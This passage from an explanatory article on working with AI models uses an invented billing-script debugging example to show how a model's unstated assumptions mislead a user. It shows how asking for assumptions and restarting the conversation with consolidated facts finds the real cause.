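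Experience also seems to help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) describes another Anthropic study, of more than a million conversations, in which experienced users got better results. They may have better habits, or they may choose tasks that suit the model. Neither study shows how often people consolidate their requirements or start again.

### A debugging session

In this invented example, Mia runs the billing for a small magazine. She tells a model that some subscribers paid twice overnight, and she pastes in the billing script. If the bank doesn't reply, the script waits 30 seconds and tries the payment again. The model replies, "The retry is causing the double charges. Remove it."

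A slow bank could cause this, so the model's reading of the script is reasonable. But it depends on the unstated assumption that only one copy of the script was running. Mia removes the retry. The following night, more subscribers pay twice and, with no retry, a brief fault at the bank means several others don't pay at all.

Mia then mentions that the two charges in each pair happened in the same second. A retry would have come at least 30 seconds later, so this rules out the model's explanation. The model instead suggests that the old script is still in memory and tells her to restart the server. When she adds that the magazine got a second server on Monday, the model tells her to remove the retry there too.

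Suppose Mia had ended her first message with, "Before you suggest a fix, tell me what you're assuming and what I could check that would prove you wrong." A good reply would say that the retry is a likely cause if only one copy of the script is running, and that the two charges should then be at least 30 seconds apart. Mia would check the payment log, see that the charges were closer together than that, and leave the script alone.

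She then starts a new conversation with a single message containing the script, the double charges, their identical times, and the fact that the second server is a copy of the first. She leaves out the theory about the retry. If she had asked the model to write the summary, she might have had to delete a line saying the retry caused the problem.

The model replies that both servers may be running the billing job and suggests checking the schedule on the new one. She finds the job there and turns it off. The script skips anyone already marked as paid, so only subscribers whom both servers processed at the same time had paid twice.

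Asking the model to list its assumptions would have helped less if it had listed only that Mia had pasted the latest version of the script. Mia might also have left out the new server, thinking it had nothing to do with billing. Her message would still have included the identical times, which would have given the model a reason to ask whether anything else was running the script.
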